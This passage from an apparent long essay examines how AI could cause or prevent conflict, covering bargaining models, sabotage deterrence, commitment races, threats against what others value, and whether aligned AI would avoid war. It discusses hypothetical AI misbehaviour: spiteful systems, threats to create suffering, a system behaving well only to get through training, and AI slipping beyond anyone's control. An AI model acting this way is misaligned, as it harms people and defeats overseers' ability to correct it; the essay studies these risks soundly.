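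Verification is more useful than intelligence here because it can make the rising state's promise to limit its AI development believable to its rival. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warn that military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors would have to examine both military and commercial secrets. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that AI systems might one day do the inspecting and report only whether a site complied, though they call the idea speculative.

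### Sabotage as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* also argues that the threat of preventive attack can deter states from bidding for AI dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues write that any state that tries should expect its rivals to disable the project. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

Rivals would begin with espionage. Then they might corrupt a training run or make its chips fail more often, which could pass for bad luck because training is unpredictable. If covert sabotage failed, they could openly attack data centres or power plants, first with cyberweapons and then with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. A state could try to protect its project by building underground, but construction would take three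 to five times as long and would not stop hackers or disloyal employees.

They think governments would have to maintain the arrangement. Governments would need a shared understanding of which action would provoke which response, so that nobody mistook sabotage for the start of a war. Governments should also build data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and allow inspections that can distinguish an attempt to build superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service.

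If the threat works, it prevents the sudden shift of power, and the situation in the example above never arises. But it also reduces what a state loses by attacking, which in Fearon's model narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept. Low-level sabotage could become common even if war did not, and each incident could escalate.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the standoff would last. Better algorithms and distributed training would eventually make large data centres unnecessary, leaving rivals with less to attack. If developers became very good at stopping hackers and saboteurs, rivals could attack only with missiles, and a government might fire them at a site it wrongly believed held a secret project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence deserves study because it could gain time, and they leave open whether deterrence or a race would be more likely to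 lead to nuclear escalation.

### What research on cooperation could add

If nobody can believe the rising state's promise, that state could make the promise easier to keep by giving up some of its future power. Some states have created demilitarised zones or abandoned arms programmes to avoid war, and Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why states don't always do this. In the two-period example, an enforceable limit on the rising state's AI that kept its rival's chance at 0.4 rather than 0.1 would prevent the attack.

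In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a harder case, in which the United States acquires the power to crush its adversaries and has to convince them beforehand that it won't. Losing money or reputation staked on a promise today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made rich and dominant. Its leaders might also be replaced or change their minds. Patell and Guest discuss measures such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave, and using hardware to keep certain capabilities out of AI systems.

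They think such promises would be hard to believe if everyone were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power. Real adversaries would be less certain, which would make the promises easier to believe. The declining state in the two-period example prefers war by only 10, so a promise of 50 in the second period will satisfy it if it thinks its rival is more than 20% likely to keep the promise. Research could therefore prevent a war without making commitments perfectly reliable.

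Even so, much of what would reduce these dangers is not machine learning research. In 2023, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside recommended safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI as remedies for the race. The agreement between Biden and Xi did not depend on a new algorithm. Clarke and Whittlestone found in 2022 that nobody had explored in depth how AI might improve cooperation. One idea they took from Dafoe and colleagues was better machine translation, but that would not help the two states in the power-shift example, because they don't misunderstand each other.

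The best reply is that diplomats sometimes need tools that don't exist yet. They can negotiate a limit on AI development, but they cannot invent an inspection method that both armies will tolerate or an AI system that will refuse to help its own government break a treaty. This is a much stronger reason for research on commitment and verification than for cooperative AI as a whole. It is a weak reason for research that teaches artificial agents to share or return favours, unless governments start letting such agents negotiate for them.

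Enforcement is the least developed part. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want enforceable international agreements, but they found few concrete proposals for penalties strong enough to stop a major power from racing ahead. They mention severe economic sanctions as a baseline, but these might not deter a government that expected to dominate the world economy within a few years.

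## The case that AI systems will fight each other

The Center on Long-Term Risk's concern about conflict between AI systems starts from the possibility that advanced systems may one day bargain as states do now, with no higher authority to enforce their agreements. Jesse Clifton, who directed the Center until January 2025, set out this concern in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a research agenda that first appeared as a series of forum posts in December 2019. The Center's *Research Overview* still lists the agenda as an influence on its priorities.

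The agenda is about "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton argues that if several such systems exist, they may fail to agree despite their intelligence, and that the losses could grow with their power. The losses might include suffering if one system carries out a threat against something another cares about. Clifton also thinks the people who design early systems can make such failures less likely.

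The first part of this argument is uncertain, because one system or one government could come to control everything and would then have nobody left to fight. Clifton accepts that a single dominant actor looks safer for that reason, at least once it has won, but notes that scholars of international relations have long disagreed about which distributions of power are safest. The struggle for dominance could also be a catastrophic conflict itself.

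The agenda also covers conflict between people who use AI. Clifton points out that people using narrow but powerful AI tools could fail to cooperate just as disastrously as AI systems could. For example, the agenda would cover a government that used AI to devise a threat and make it believable, even if people made all the decisions.

In a 2021 overview of research at the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton assumed, without giving an estimate, that the chance of a catastrophe was high enough to matter, and acknowledged that "some very smart people disagree". So the case rests on showing how conflict could happen, and the overview lists five causes.

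### Five causes of conflict

Two of the causes, private information and the inability to commit, come from Fearon. Clifton argues that private information may still matter between AI systems, because even unlimited evidence about an agent's past behaviour may not show what it would do in a new situation. It might matter less than it does between states, though, since AI systems could study far more evidence about each other than Russia had about Japan in 1904.

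Rohin Shah (2021), in the *Alignment Newsletter*, summarised Clifton's example, which uses the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a way to split $10, and if the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Suppose a responder has played many times and has always rejected offers below $4. It may be protecting a reputation that will bring it better offers later, or it may have committed itself to never taking less. Both explanations fit every game it has played. They predict different behaviour only in a single game with no future, where a responder that cared only about its reputation would accept $1 and one that had committed itself would refuse.

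The proposer could safely offer $4 and keep $6. If it offers $1, it keeps $9 if the responder accepts. Offering $1 is better on average if the proposer is more than two-thirds sure that the responder was protecting its reputation, because two-thirds of $9 is $6. A perfectly rational proposer might therefore accept almost a one-in-three chance that the deal fails.

In the power-shift example, the declining state's problem is that the rising state cannot commit to restraint once it is stronger. Clifton mentions the Peloponnesian War, which some historians attribute to Sparta's need to act before Athens grew too strong. An AI system that was improving quickly would be in Athens's position. Its rivals might prefer to fight it now, even if it promised not to use its greater power against them later.

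The third cause of conflict is misread actions. Suppose two AI systems have agreed to limit their use of a shared resource, and each checks on the other once a day. Each check has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly detecting a breach. Over 100 days they make 200 checks, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If each is committed to punishing the first breach forever, their cooperation will probably collapse even though neither cheated. They could agree to forgive occasional breaches, but then either could occasionally cheat without being punished.

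The fourth cause is incompatible commitments, such as the demands for 50 and 70 per cent in DiGiovanni's model. The Center has given this cause the most attention.

The last cause is a wish to harm. Clifton draws on research into the evolution of aggression, spite and revenge in humans. Harming others may have helped our ancestors punish people who wronged them, or show rivals that they would accept losses to win. It may also have helped them get ahead of unrelated competitors, or strengthen their own group against outsiders. People could then have come to want harm for its own sake, rather than as a useful tactic.

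AI systems that train against one another might face similar pressures. In a contest where only the higher score counts, an agent gains by giving up one point to destroy three of its opponent's. An agent that learned to do this might keep doing it in situations where both sides could do well.

Such a preference would narrow the bargaining range in Fearon's model. In the original example, any split of the 100 points that gave A between 50 and 70 was better for both sides than war. Suppose each side also values every point the other loses at half a point of its own. A then insists on at least 56.7, and B will concede no more than 63.3, so the range is a third as wide as before. If each side valued the other's losses as much as its own gains, the range would shrink to the single point of 60. In this model, mild spite leaves much less room for mistakes about strength or resolve, though it doesn't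 cause a war by itself.

Clifton left open how an AI system might come to want harm on a vast scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk now studies the more modest question of how traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness arise in language models.

A wish to harm could be a failure of alignment, since few principals would want their AI systems to be spiteful. Clifton thinks the other four causes could lead to catastrophic conflict even between systems that serve their principals faithfully.

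### The game of Chicken

Game theorists often use the game of Chicken to study incompatible commitments. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can yield or dare. Clifton's agenda gives these payoffs, with A's first:

| | B yields | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A dares | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A should dare if B is certain to yield, and yield if B is certain to dare. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, each with one driver daring and the other yielding. Each driver prefers the outcome in which the other yields, and they cannot work out from the game alone which outcome to expect.

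In another equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. Let q be the probability that B dares. If A yields, its average payoff is −q. If A dares, its average payoff is (1 − q) − 10q, or 1 − 11q. A is willing to choose at random only if these payoffs are equal, so q must be 0.1. The same reasoning applies to B, so each driver dares 10 per cent of the time, and they crash 1 per cent of the time.

If each driver loses L in a crash instead of 10, each dares with probability 1/L and they crash with probability 1/L². When L is 1,000, they crash once in a million games. Each driver's average loss from crashes also falls, from 0.1 to 0.001, because the probability of a crash falls faster than the loss per crash rises.

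Showing that conflict between very powerful systems would be terrible isn't enough to support the AI-conflict rationale. The expected damage may still not be large, because systems that understood how terrible conflict would be might take correspondingly greater care to avoid it, much as nuclear weapons have made leaders more cautious about war.

But the calculation assumes that each driver knows how likely the other is to dare. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) starts from the observation that agents in games like Chicken may fail to coordinate on an efficient outcome. A 2026 post listed in the Center on Long-Term Risk's overview goes further and says it is confused to assume that agents will play an equilibrium.

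Mistaken beliefs can lead two drivers to crash every time they meet. Suppose a crash costs 10 and each driver thinks the other dares only 5 per cent of the time. Daring then seems to be worth 1 − 11 × 0.05 = 0.45 and yielding −0.05, so both drivers dare.

But this mistake becomes less likely as the stakes rise. If a crash means a loss of 1,000, a driver will dare only if it thinks the chance that the other dares is below one in a thousand. Few agents could be so sure about a stranger. A very large catastrophe of this kind is therefore plausible only if both sides have some reason to be almost certain that the other will back down.

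### Commitment races

In a game of chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other driver has reason to expect the other to yield. The other driver can now only yield or crash, and is more likely to yield the worse the crash would be. Both drivers know this, so each wants to throw out their wheel first.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that advanced AI systems might get caught in races to commit first. The argument is about agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their choices came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats themselves. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

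Two agents can also commit to incompatible demands at the same time. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes two AI systems that could each build a successor that will always demand 60 per cent of some resource, for a total of 120 per cent. Because each system needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before either finds out about the other's.

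Making the commitments conditional may not prevent this. Suppose each system demands 60 per cent unless it discovers that the other has made an incompatible demand. An opponent that knows about this exception can exploit it, for instance by demanding 90 per cent and waiting for the first system to back down. Each system may therefore decide that it is safer to leave the exception out.

Even so, being able to commit doesn't make disaster likely among agents who understand the race. Suppose that before a game of Chicken with a crash cost of 10, each driver has one chance to throw out the wheel without seeing what the other does. If both keep their wheels, they play the random equilibrium as before. Throwing out the wheel is a gamble because the other driver may do the same, so in a random equilibrium each does it only about 11 per cent of the time. The overall chance of a crash roughly doubles,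 from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. With a crash cost of 1,000, the chance also doubles, but only to two in a million.

Kokotajlo responds to this kind of reassurance by arguing that agents may commit before they understand what they are doing. All of them would benefit from learning more first, but each gains by committing while it still knows little. This race to commit depends on how much an agent has learned about the others when it binds itself, rather than on clock time, so two systems that have never met can still both commit too early and end up worse off.

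Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each think about game theory for a while and then rewrite themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. But they define bullying slightly differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its standard, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, their policies of punishing bullies lock them into all-out war.

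The two standards can produce very different splits. Suppose A and B have 100 units of computing power to divide, and A can use all of it but B can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, since no other feasible split has a larger product. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of the most it could use, which is 66.7 for A and 33.3 for B. If A has adopted the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B the Nash solution, each asks for what it considers a fair share, but their demands add up to 116.7 and each thinks the other is bullying it.

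Neither system in this story is greedy or misinformed about the computing power. Each could have avoided the war by leaving some room for other reasonable ideas of fairness, but that would have meant accepting less than its own standard allows, and an opponent might exploit that willingness.

One objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that people find it difficult to bind themselves, while an AI system might only have to alter its code. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against than people and have less need to protect their reputations. People also do threaten and fight each other where no authority restrains them.

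The law restrains which commitments people can make, but it may not restrain AI systems in the same way. Clifton observes that people can sign binding contracts, which has probably made them much richer, but a blackmailer can't ask a court to jail him if he fails to carry out his threat. The law enforces many helpful commitments and few harmful ones, whereas an AI system that could rewrite itself might be equally able to make both kinds.

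Kokotajlo described the original claims as weakly held and was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem. Later writers haven't settled the matter. The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued in April 2025 that a superintelligence could escape the race by committing before it simulated the other side. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

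The weakest part of the case is the claim that powerful systems would bind themselves irrevocably while still ignorant. A system able to do so would also have reason to keep its options open. But the case doesn't depend on every system making this mistake, and a single early commitment could be very hard to reverse.

### Threats against what others value

In a comment on the preface to the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, Shah wrote that it would hardly be more useful to an amoral AI system for people to suffer than for them not to exist. Shah saw conflict and threats that are carried out as the most plausible exceptions.

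An AI system can threaten to cause suffering even if it is indifferent to suffering. Suppose one system wants to prevent suffering and controls something that another wants. The second can threaten to create suffering unless the first hands it over. If the first gives in, nobody suffers. But if the first has committed never to give in and the second has committed to carry out every threat, the suffering happens and neither gains anything.

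Carrying out a threat normally leaves the system that made it worse off, so once the threat has failed, a system that hasn't committed to carrying it out would usually have no reason to do so. This is why the Center connects s-risks so closely with credible commitments.

The reassuring result from Chicken is also weaker here, because the two sides don't lose equally. Suppose a crash is an executed threat, in which the threatener loses 10 and the target loses 1,000. In the random equilibrium, each side's chance of daring depends on how much the other would lose in a crash. The threatener dares with probability 1/1,000 and the target refuses to yield with probability 1/10. They crash once in 10,000 games on average, so the target's average loss from crashes is 0.1 per game.

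The target lost the same amount on average when a crash took 10 from each side. When the threat is a hundred times worse for the target, it is carried out a hundredth as often, so the average harm to the target stays the same. Even if both sides play the equilibrium, then, worse threats don't reduce the expected harm to what the target values if the threatener still loses little by carrying them out.

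Giving an AI system good values therefore also gives others something to threaten. Kokotajlo worried that people might build an AI system that shared their values, see it drawn into fights with systems that had other values, and wish they had instead built a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI with a trivial goal. An enemy threatening what a paperclip maximiser values could do little worse than destroy paperclips.

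### Choices that are hard to reverse

The Center wants to work on these problems now because early designs may limit what later systems can do. In the 2021 overview, Clifton noted that even well-aligned early systems would face a bargaining problem when designing their successors. Someone should at least check that early systems won't lock in behaviour that makes later bargaining fail.

In 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk described a remote scenario in which a seemingly sensible safety rule removes an AI system's defence against threats. Developers forbid the system to change its values without human approval, and a war between AI systems then kills everyone who could give approval. The surviving system can no longer adopt a surrogate goal, a harmless goal that draws threats away from what it really values. The Center suggests making an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot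 reach any humans, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment.

Designers won't always know which choice is safer. If AI systems can inspect one another, each may notice that the other is about to make a dangerous commitment and respond in time. But Clifton also points out that a driver has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it happen. Inspection could prevent some simultaneous commitments while making it more rewarding to commit first.

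In another, more clearly helpful example from Clifton, two countries that trusted the same war simulator could let a simulated war decide who gets a disputed territory, much as a lottery could in Fearon's model. For AI systems able to make binding promises, agreeing on the simulator might be harder than honouring the result.

### Weighing suffering against extinction

Even if conflict between AI systems could cause suffering on a vast scale, other dangers might deserve more attention. Shah thought the agenda made sense for people who believe that s-risks matter far more than other existential risks. People who consider s-risks worse, but not overwhelmingly so, should in Shah's view generally prefer other technical safety research, because an AI system that doesn't care about people is a more likely failure and one that researchers can more easily address.

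An invented example shows how much the comparison between the two risks depends on the moral judgement. Suppose there is a 5 per cent risk that an indifferent AI system causes human extinction and a 0.1 per cent risk that a conflict causes vast suffering. If extinction has a badness of 1 and the suffering has a badness of w, the expected badness is 0.05 for extinction and 0.001 × w for the conflict, and the two are equal when w is 50. Even if they agree about every fact, someone who thinks the suffering would be ten times as bad as extinction should worry more about the indifferent AI, and someone who thinks it would be a thousand times as bad should worry more about the conflict.

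Clifton didn't try to persuade everyone to adopt a high value of w, and told another reader of the preface that the agenda favoured directions that were especially important for reducing s-risks but also valuable to people with other priorities. According to the 2021 overview, those people have reason to care because conflict between AI systems could itself destroy humanity, make other existential risks worse, or waste so many resources that civilisation falls far short of what it could have been.

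This reply lowers the break-even point by an amount that depends on how likely the more ordinary catastrophes are. If conflict also carries a 1 per cent risk of something as bad as extinction, its expected badness is 0.01 + 0.001 × w, and the two dangers are equal when w is 40. If that risk is 4 per cent, they are equal when w is 10. Clifton conceded that, even so, the work was more clearly important to people who prioritise preventing suffering.

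Another reader told Shah that parts of the agenda also bear on indifferent AI. Many safety proposals keep a human in the loop, so it matters when people believe an AI system's promises. Shah still wouldn't recommend those parts to someone mainly worried about indifferent AI, because other research addresses that problem more directly. But Shah revised the comment to avoid implying that the agenda was useful only for s-risks, and added that it might be quite important for research on strategy.

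How much effort a risk deserves also depends on how easily research can reduce it, not only on its size. Clifton suggests that preventing only catastrophic conflicts should be easier than preventing them and also securing everything else people want from AI. But Clifton adds that general work on alignment or cooperation might be the best way to prevent catastrophic conflict, and that keeping an already misaligned system out of conflicts may be harder than preventing the misalignment would have been.

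In the original example, suppose a given amount of research would remove 1 per cent of the extinction risk. If the same amount would remove 5 per cent of the conflict risk, the break-even value of w falls from 50 to 10. If it would remove only 0.1 per cent, the break-even value rises to 500. These percentages matter as much as the moral weight, and nobody knows them well.

Some people choose values of w so large that the other numbers hardly matter. One reader of *S-risks*, a forum post on the subject, thought that such an outcome could be more than a million times worse than extinction without being a million times less likely. Another reader didn't accept the figure, at least as a ratio of expected values. With w at a million, the conflict risk in the example outweighs a 5 per cent risk of extinction if it exceeds one in 20 million. No present evidence about AI systems could show that the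 risk is smaller than that. People who accept such a weight will therefore favour the agenda almost regardless of the arguments about Chicken and commitment races, which must succeed to persuade anyone else.

Shah later wrote more warmly about cooperative AI as a whole, agreeing in the 2021 newsletter that AI systems with better cooperative skills should be less likely to fall into conflicts and commitment races. But Shah felt best about AI that promotes cooperation between others, including people, because it seemed to offer the most room for improvement and could help address nuclear war, biological risks and climate change.

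## Would capable, aligned AI prevent conflict anyway?

Research on preventing conflict between AI systems would be unnecessary if ordinary progress in AI prevented it anyway. A capable system should be able to find a settlement that is better than war, and a system that does what its principal wants shouldn't start a war its principal would hate. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni examined this reasoning in three posts in October 2022. The first, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* from the Center on Long-Term Risk, distinguishes conflicts that the systems' principals endorse from conflicts that they don't. The human-conflict rationale mostly concerns endorsed conflicts, and the AI-conflict rationale mostly concerns unendorsed ones.

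### A deadlock over a territory

Suppose two states, A and B, each send an AI to negotiate over a territory worth 100. Each state would win a war with probability 0.5 and lose 10 by fighting, so war is worth 40 to each. Any split that gives A between 40 and 60 is better for both than war. Even so, the AIs fail to agree and the states go to war.

In one version of the story, A's leader wants the war because it would please supporters, which is worth 15 to the leader, while other people would bear the losses. War is then worth 50 + 15 = 65 to the leader, but B will give up at most 60. A's negotiator rejects every offer because its principal wants it to, and a more closely aligned negotiator would do the same. The remedy is to change the leader's aims or incentives. For example, if voters held the leader accountable for the 10 that the country would lose in the war, the leader would settle for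 55.

In another version, both leaders would gladly split the territory evenly. To get a better deal, A's negotiator binds itself to fight unless A gets 55, and B's negotiator does the same for B at the same moment. Either state would have accepted the other's demand, since 45 is better than war, but the two demands add up to 110. Here the negotiators' design is at fault. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests commitments with a fallback, so that if the demands clash, both negotiators switch to another bargaining procedure. If the fallback were a fair lottery for the whole territory, each state could expect 50 instead of the 40 it expects from war. The negotiators might also disagree about the fallback, so they might need a second one.

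The Center on Long-Term Risk calls a conflict unendorsed if it results from a sequence of decisions that none of the principals would endorse after proper reflection. It admits this definition is vague. A leader's approval at the time isn't enough to make a war endorsed. For example, A's leader might have personally approved the demand for 55 without imagining that B would also demand 55.

A leader can endorse a war without liking war. In the earlier power-shift example, the declining state attacks because its rival can't make a believable promise, and its leader might endorse the attack but prefer an enforceable treaty. Better tools for making commitments could prevent that war without changing what anyone wants. So technical research can also help with endorsed conflict, though the sequence leaves out problems that are purely about human motives.

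### Why capable systems might still fight

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, technical work on conflict can make a difference only if two conditions hold. Advanced AI systems must sometimes get into conflicts that are costly for people, and work on intent alignment (getting AI systems to try to do what their principals want) must not make the work on conflict redundant. It would be redundant if aligned systems never started unendorsed conflicts and nobody could influence how misaligned systems fight. The Center expects most disagreement to be about how likely the scenarios are, not whether they are possible.

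In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) proved that alignment and individual skill aren't enough to guarantee a good outcome. In their model, each principal leaves all decisions to one agent. Even if every agent wants exactly what its principal wants and responds perfectly to the other agents, the principals can lose an arbitrarily large amount because the agents fail to cooperate.

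One example involves two self-driving cars that can each take a motorway, worth 6, or a beachfront road, worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion reduces its value to each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront road. Suppose each car's goals match its passengers' exactly. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If they took turns using the motorway alone, each would average 4.

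Cars that could make binding promises would agree to take turns. The theorem therefore leaves open whether advanced AI systems will have that ability, and Clifton gives good reasons to think they might. Two systems could let each other inspect copies of themselves, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. They could also use secrets without giving them away. If state A had a hidden weapon, showing it to state B would prove A's strength but help B defend against it. Instead, copies of the two states' AI negotiators could inspect each other and report only what the states needed to reach a bargain.

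Clifton also gives three reasons why this might not happen. Systems that rivals can inspect may take longer to build, and a state that waits for them could fall behind. AI systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can redesign themselves or check what a rival intends. And some systems may be so complex that only computationally demanding simulations could show how willing they are to fight.

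The second of these worries seems the most serious, because launching a cyberattack probably requires much less skill than proving that you don't plan one. The worry about complexity mainly concerns AI civilisations in the far future. None of the three worries is needed to explain the war between the two negotiators that each demanded 55. Both made fully believable commitments, but without knowing what the other would do.

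Conflict could also occur because it doesn't set back the AI systems' own goals. A purely spiteful system might prefer conflict to any deal, and an unforgiving one might rather punish its opponent forever than accept a settlement it didn't choose. Clifton thinks such extreme cases are unlikely, but milder forms of either trait would still make agreement harder.

### When an aligned system starts an unwanted war

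An aligned system can avoid many mistakes by asking its principal. The third post, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), accepts that such a system should check its understanding before doing anything irreversible. Two things must therefore go wrong for the system to end up in a war its principal does not endorse: it must lack a skill that cooperation requires or misunderstand what its principal wants, and asking must fail to prevent the war.

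An AI that asks its leader for instructions in a crisis may be asking too late if the damaging decision was made years earlier. Suppose A's leader chooses a negotiator that rivals can't inspect, because one they could inspect would take two more years to build. Later, B fears a surprise attack, and A's negotiator can't prove that it isn't planning one. The negotiator asks the leader for instructions, but by then striking first may be the best option left. The leader approves the attack, but would never have approved the whole course of events that led to it. An early commitment that nobody can undo could have the same effect.

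The principal's views may also have changed. An AI adviser might gradually alter a leader's view of which compromises are acceptable, or of how to think about such questions, without trying to manipulate anyone. The negotiator then asks the leader for instructions and faithfully follows the altered view. The Center deals with this by asking what the principal would have endorsed, on reflection, when the system was deployed. This standard is sensible but hard to apply, because corruption by an AI may look much like persuasion by a good argument.

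Finally, if an attack kills A's leaders, their AI can't consult them and has to act on its own understanding of what they wanted. It might have formed that understanding by studying human negotiators, who often make the "fixed-pie error" of assuming that one side can gain only what the other loses. If the AI mistook this error for a real preference, it would reject deals that the leaders would have welcomed.

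These cases aren't equally convincing. Every principal would be dead or isolated only after an earlier catastrophe, whereas competition and a deadline are enough to produce a choice that removes later options. Good intentions also help least with such a choice, since the system and its principal may both behave sensibly at every step leading to it.

The forum post *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* adds that people already disagree about what they want, and that their aligned AI systems would act on those disagreements too quickly for human institutions to keep up. It concludes that people must resolve the conflicts themselves through democratic procedures, because no AI system would have everyone's consent. This conclusion seems too strong, since two states that can agree on a human mediator might also agree in advance on an AI one. But the argument about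 speed applies to the territory example even if both negotiators are perfectly aligned.

### Influencing a misaligned system

If developers fail to give a system the goals they intended, they will probably also fail to teach it a subtle bargaining strategy. They might still be able to influence something cruder, such as whether its goals include hurting others.

The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AI systems that guard vaults and report to human overseers. If the overseers repeatedly keep whichever system gets the higher score, they create the same pressure towards spite as the contest described earlier. Developers can see this danger without knowing exactly which goals the systems are learning. They can remove the pressure by no longer rewarding the systems for outscoring each other, even if they still can't make the systems' reports truthful.

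Human evolution is a useful comparison. An observer could have predicted from the way people competed that they would sometimes want to help or harm one another, even if the observer could not have predicted what people would end up caring about.

This approach works only early in training. Once a system understands that it is being trained and behaves well just to get through training, rewards may no longer change its goals. The approach also assumes that spite learned against one opponent would carry over to others. The Center thinks this is more likely if a system trains in several spiteful environments, because "work out what the opponent wants and harm it" is simpler than a separate rule for each opponent.

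Even if this research succeeded completely, a misaligned system could still kill everyone for other reasons. The research would mainly reduce the chance of something worse than extinction, so it matters most to people who give great weight to preventing extreme suffering. Still, it may be cheap, and it is one of the few kinds of conflict research that could help after alignment has failed.

### Leaving the problem to smarter successors

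Perhaps people should concentrate on alignment now and leave cooperation to later AI systems. Cooperation is useful for almost any goal, so more intelligent systems will often find ways to cooperate. People with aligned assistants will also be better at designing cooperative systems than people are today. If a bargaining problem would take human researchers ten years and AI assistants could work on it a hundred times as fast, the assistants would need only about five weeks. The human researchers could spend the ten years on alignment instead, without which there would be no trustworthy assistants.

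Clifton accepted much of this in the 2021 overview for the Center on Long-Term Risk, but gave five reasons to start the research earlier. One is that alignment may fail early, so the trustworthy assistants never exist. This reason doesn't depend on fast AI progress, but it supports only research that could work on misaligned systems, such as removing training that rewards spite.

Another reply is that aligned early systems might lock in a mistake when designing their successors, even if progress were slow. But a careful system with no rivals could spend the five weeks on research before committing to anything, so this reply is strongest when competitors are pressing the system to decide.

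Two of the replies depend on speed. One is that developers may be able to build very capable systems without going through a series of weaker assistants, and competition may push them to do so. People would then have to do most of the alignment work on those systems themselves, and couldn't hand the bargaining problems to assistants beforehand. The other is that the assistants may arrive, but in a world so competitive and fast-moving that even five weeks is too long.

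Finally, Clifton replies that knowing the limits of cooperation would improve strategy today. It would help people judge whether a world with many powerful AI systems could last, and how much those systems would waste through failed bargains. This knowledge would be useful however fast AI progresses, because governments and developers are already making choices that affect how many such systems there will be.

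Fast progress also strengthens the case for waiting in one respect. If capable assistants are three years away, a ten-year project that starts now won't finish before they arrive. The best early work is therefore work that can't wait and doesn't take long. The 2022 sequence similarly recommended working out how to use aligned assistants to reduce conflict, and giving less priority to questions the assistants could answer themselves. One proposal is a manual that advises overseers of AI systems on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage and which to prevent at first. It would need to keep early systems from making a disastrous commitment before they understood bargaining theory better, but it wouldn't need to solve that theory.

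### Advice for leaders

The human-conflict rationale faces a similar question, because good AI advisers might prevent wars between states without any special research on cooperation. Suppose A's leader has no private reason to want the territory war, but believes that A would win with probability 0.75 when the true figure is 0.5. The leader then values war at 75 − 10 = 65, again more than the 60 that B will concede. An adviser could prevent this war by correcting the estimate. But the adviser couldn't prevent the war if the leader valued it at 65 because it would please supporters, even though the leader would reject the same offers in both cases.

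Good advice might even make war more attractive. If AI planning cut what each side would lose by fighting from 10 to 2, the range of splits that both would accept would shrink from 20 to 4. Much smaller misjudgements could then prevent a deal. Whether AI advisers would make leaders less likely to go to war overall depends on how many wars result from mistakes rather than ambition, and on whether leaders use the advisers more to correct estimates or to plan campaigns.

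Leaders may also ignore good advice. In the research agenda, Clifton doesn't expect human overseers to bargain in a consistently rational way, and notes that people typically reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game even though they lose money. An AI adviser would also have to allow for such behaviour from the other side. Clifton mentions the criticism that some Cold War strategists did harm by applying idealised models of rationality too naively.

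Another difficulty is deciding whom the adviser serves. An adviser that served the whole country would count the soldiers' losses and advise against a war that benefited only the leader, but the leader would probably choose the adviser.

### Many people and many systems

Critch and Krueger (2020) examine this wider problem in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They call the usual alignment problem, in which one person relies on one AI system, "single/single delegation", and the case in which several people or institutions rely on several systems "multi/multi delegation". Their main concern is human extinction, so their case doesn't depend on giving suffering special weight.

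Solving the single/single problem might be enough, because people with good assistants might work out the rest. Critch and Krueger point out that engineers created the internet's protocols without a formal hierarchy. But they also mention the stock market's flash crash of 2010, which came from the trading algorithms of competing firms, and the First World War, in which generals hadn't learned how to fight with the weapons they had. They ask readers to imagine that in ten years half of humanity could think a thousand times as fast as today. Science and diplomacy might speed up enormously, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power.

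Critch and Krueger don't predict which will happen. They argue that it is wise to study multi/multi problems in technical detail before the world becomes so unstable that the answers are needed. This is a reasonable case for doing some work early, but it doesn't settle how much effort to divert from ordinary alignment research.

Some cooperation failures could occur without any conflict. In one scenario, a group runs a powerful AI system that lacks one key ability, and another group publishes an algorithm that supplies it. The system learns about the algorithm and becomes too powerful for anyone to stop. Each group may endorse its own actions, but neither would endorse the result. An agreement between developers to assess the combined effects of their work might prevent this, but a more peaceful leader or a better negotiator would not.

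### War between AI and humanity

AI systems might also fight humanity. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model to AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, who can reason strategically and who are roughly as powerful as people. Far stronger systems would have no need to bargain with humanity. Neither rationale covers this case neatly, because the AI systems wouldn't be acting for any human and their opponents would be people. Successful alignment would remove the conflict between goals, but greater capability alone might not prevent war.

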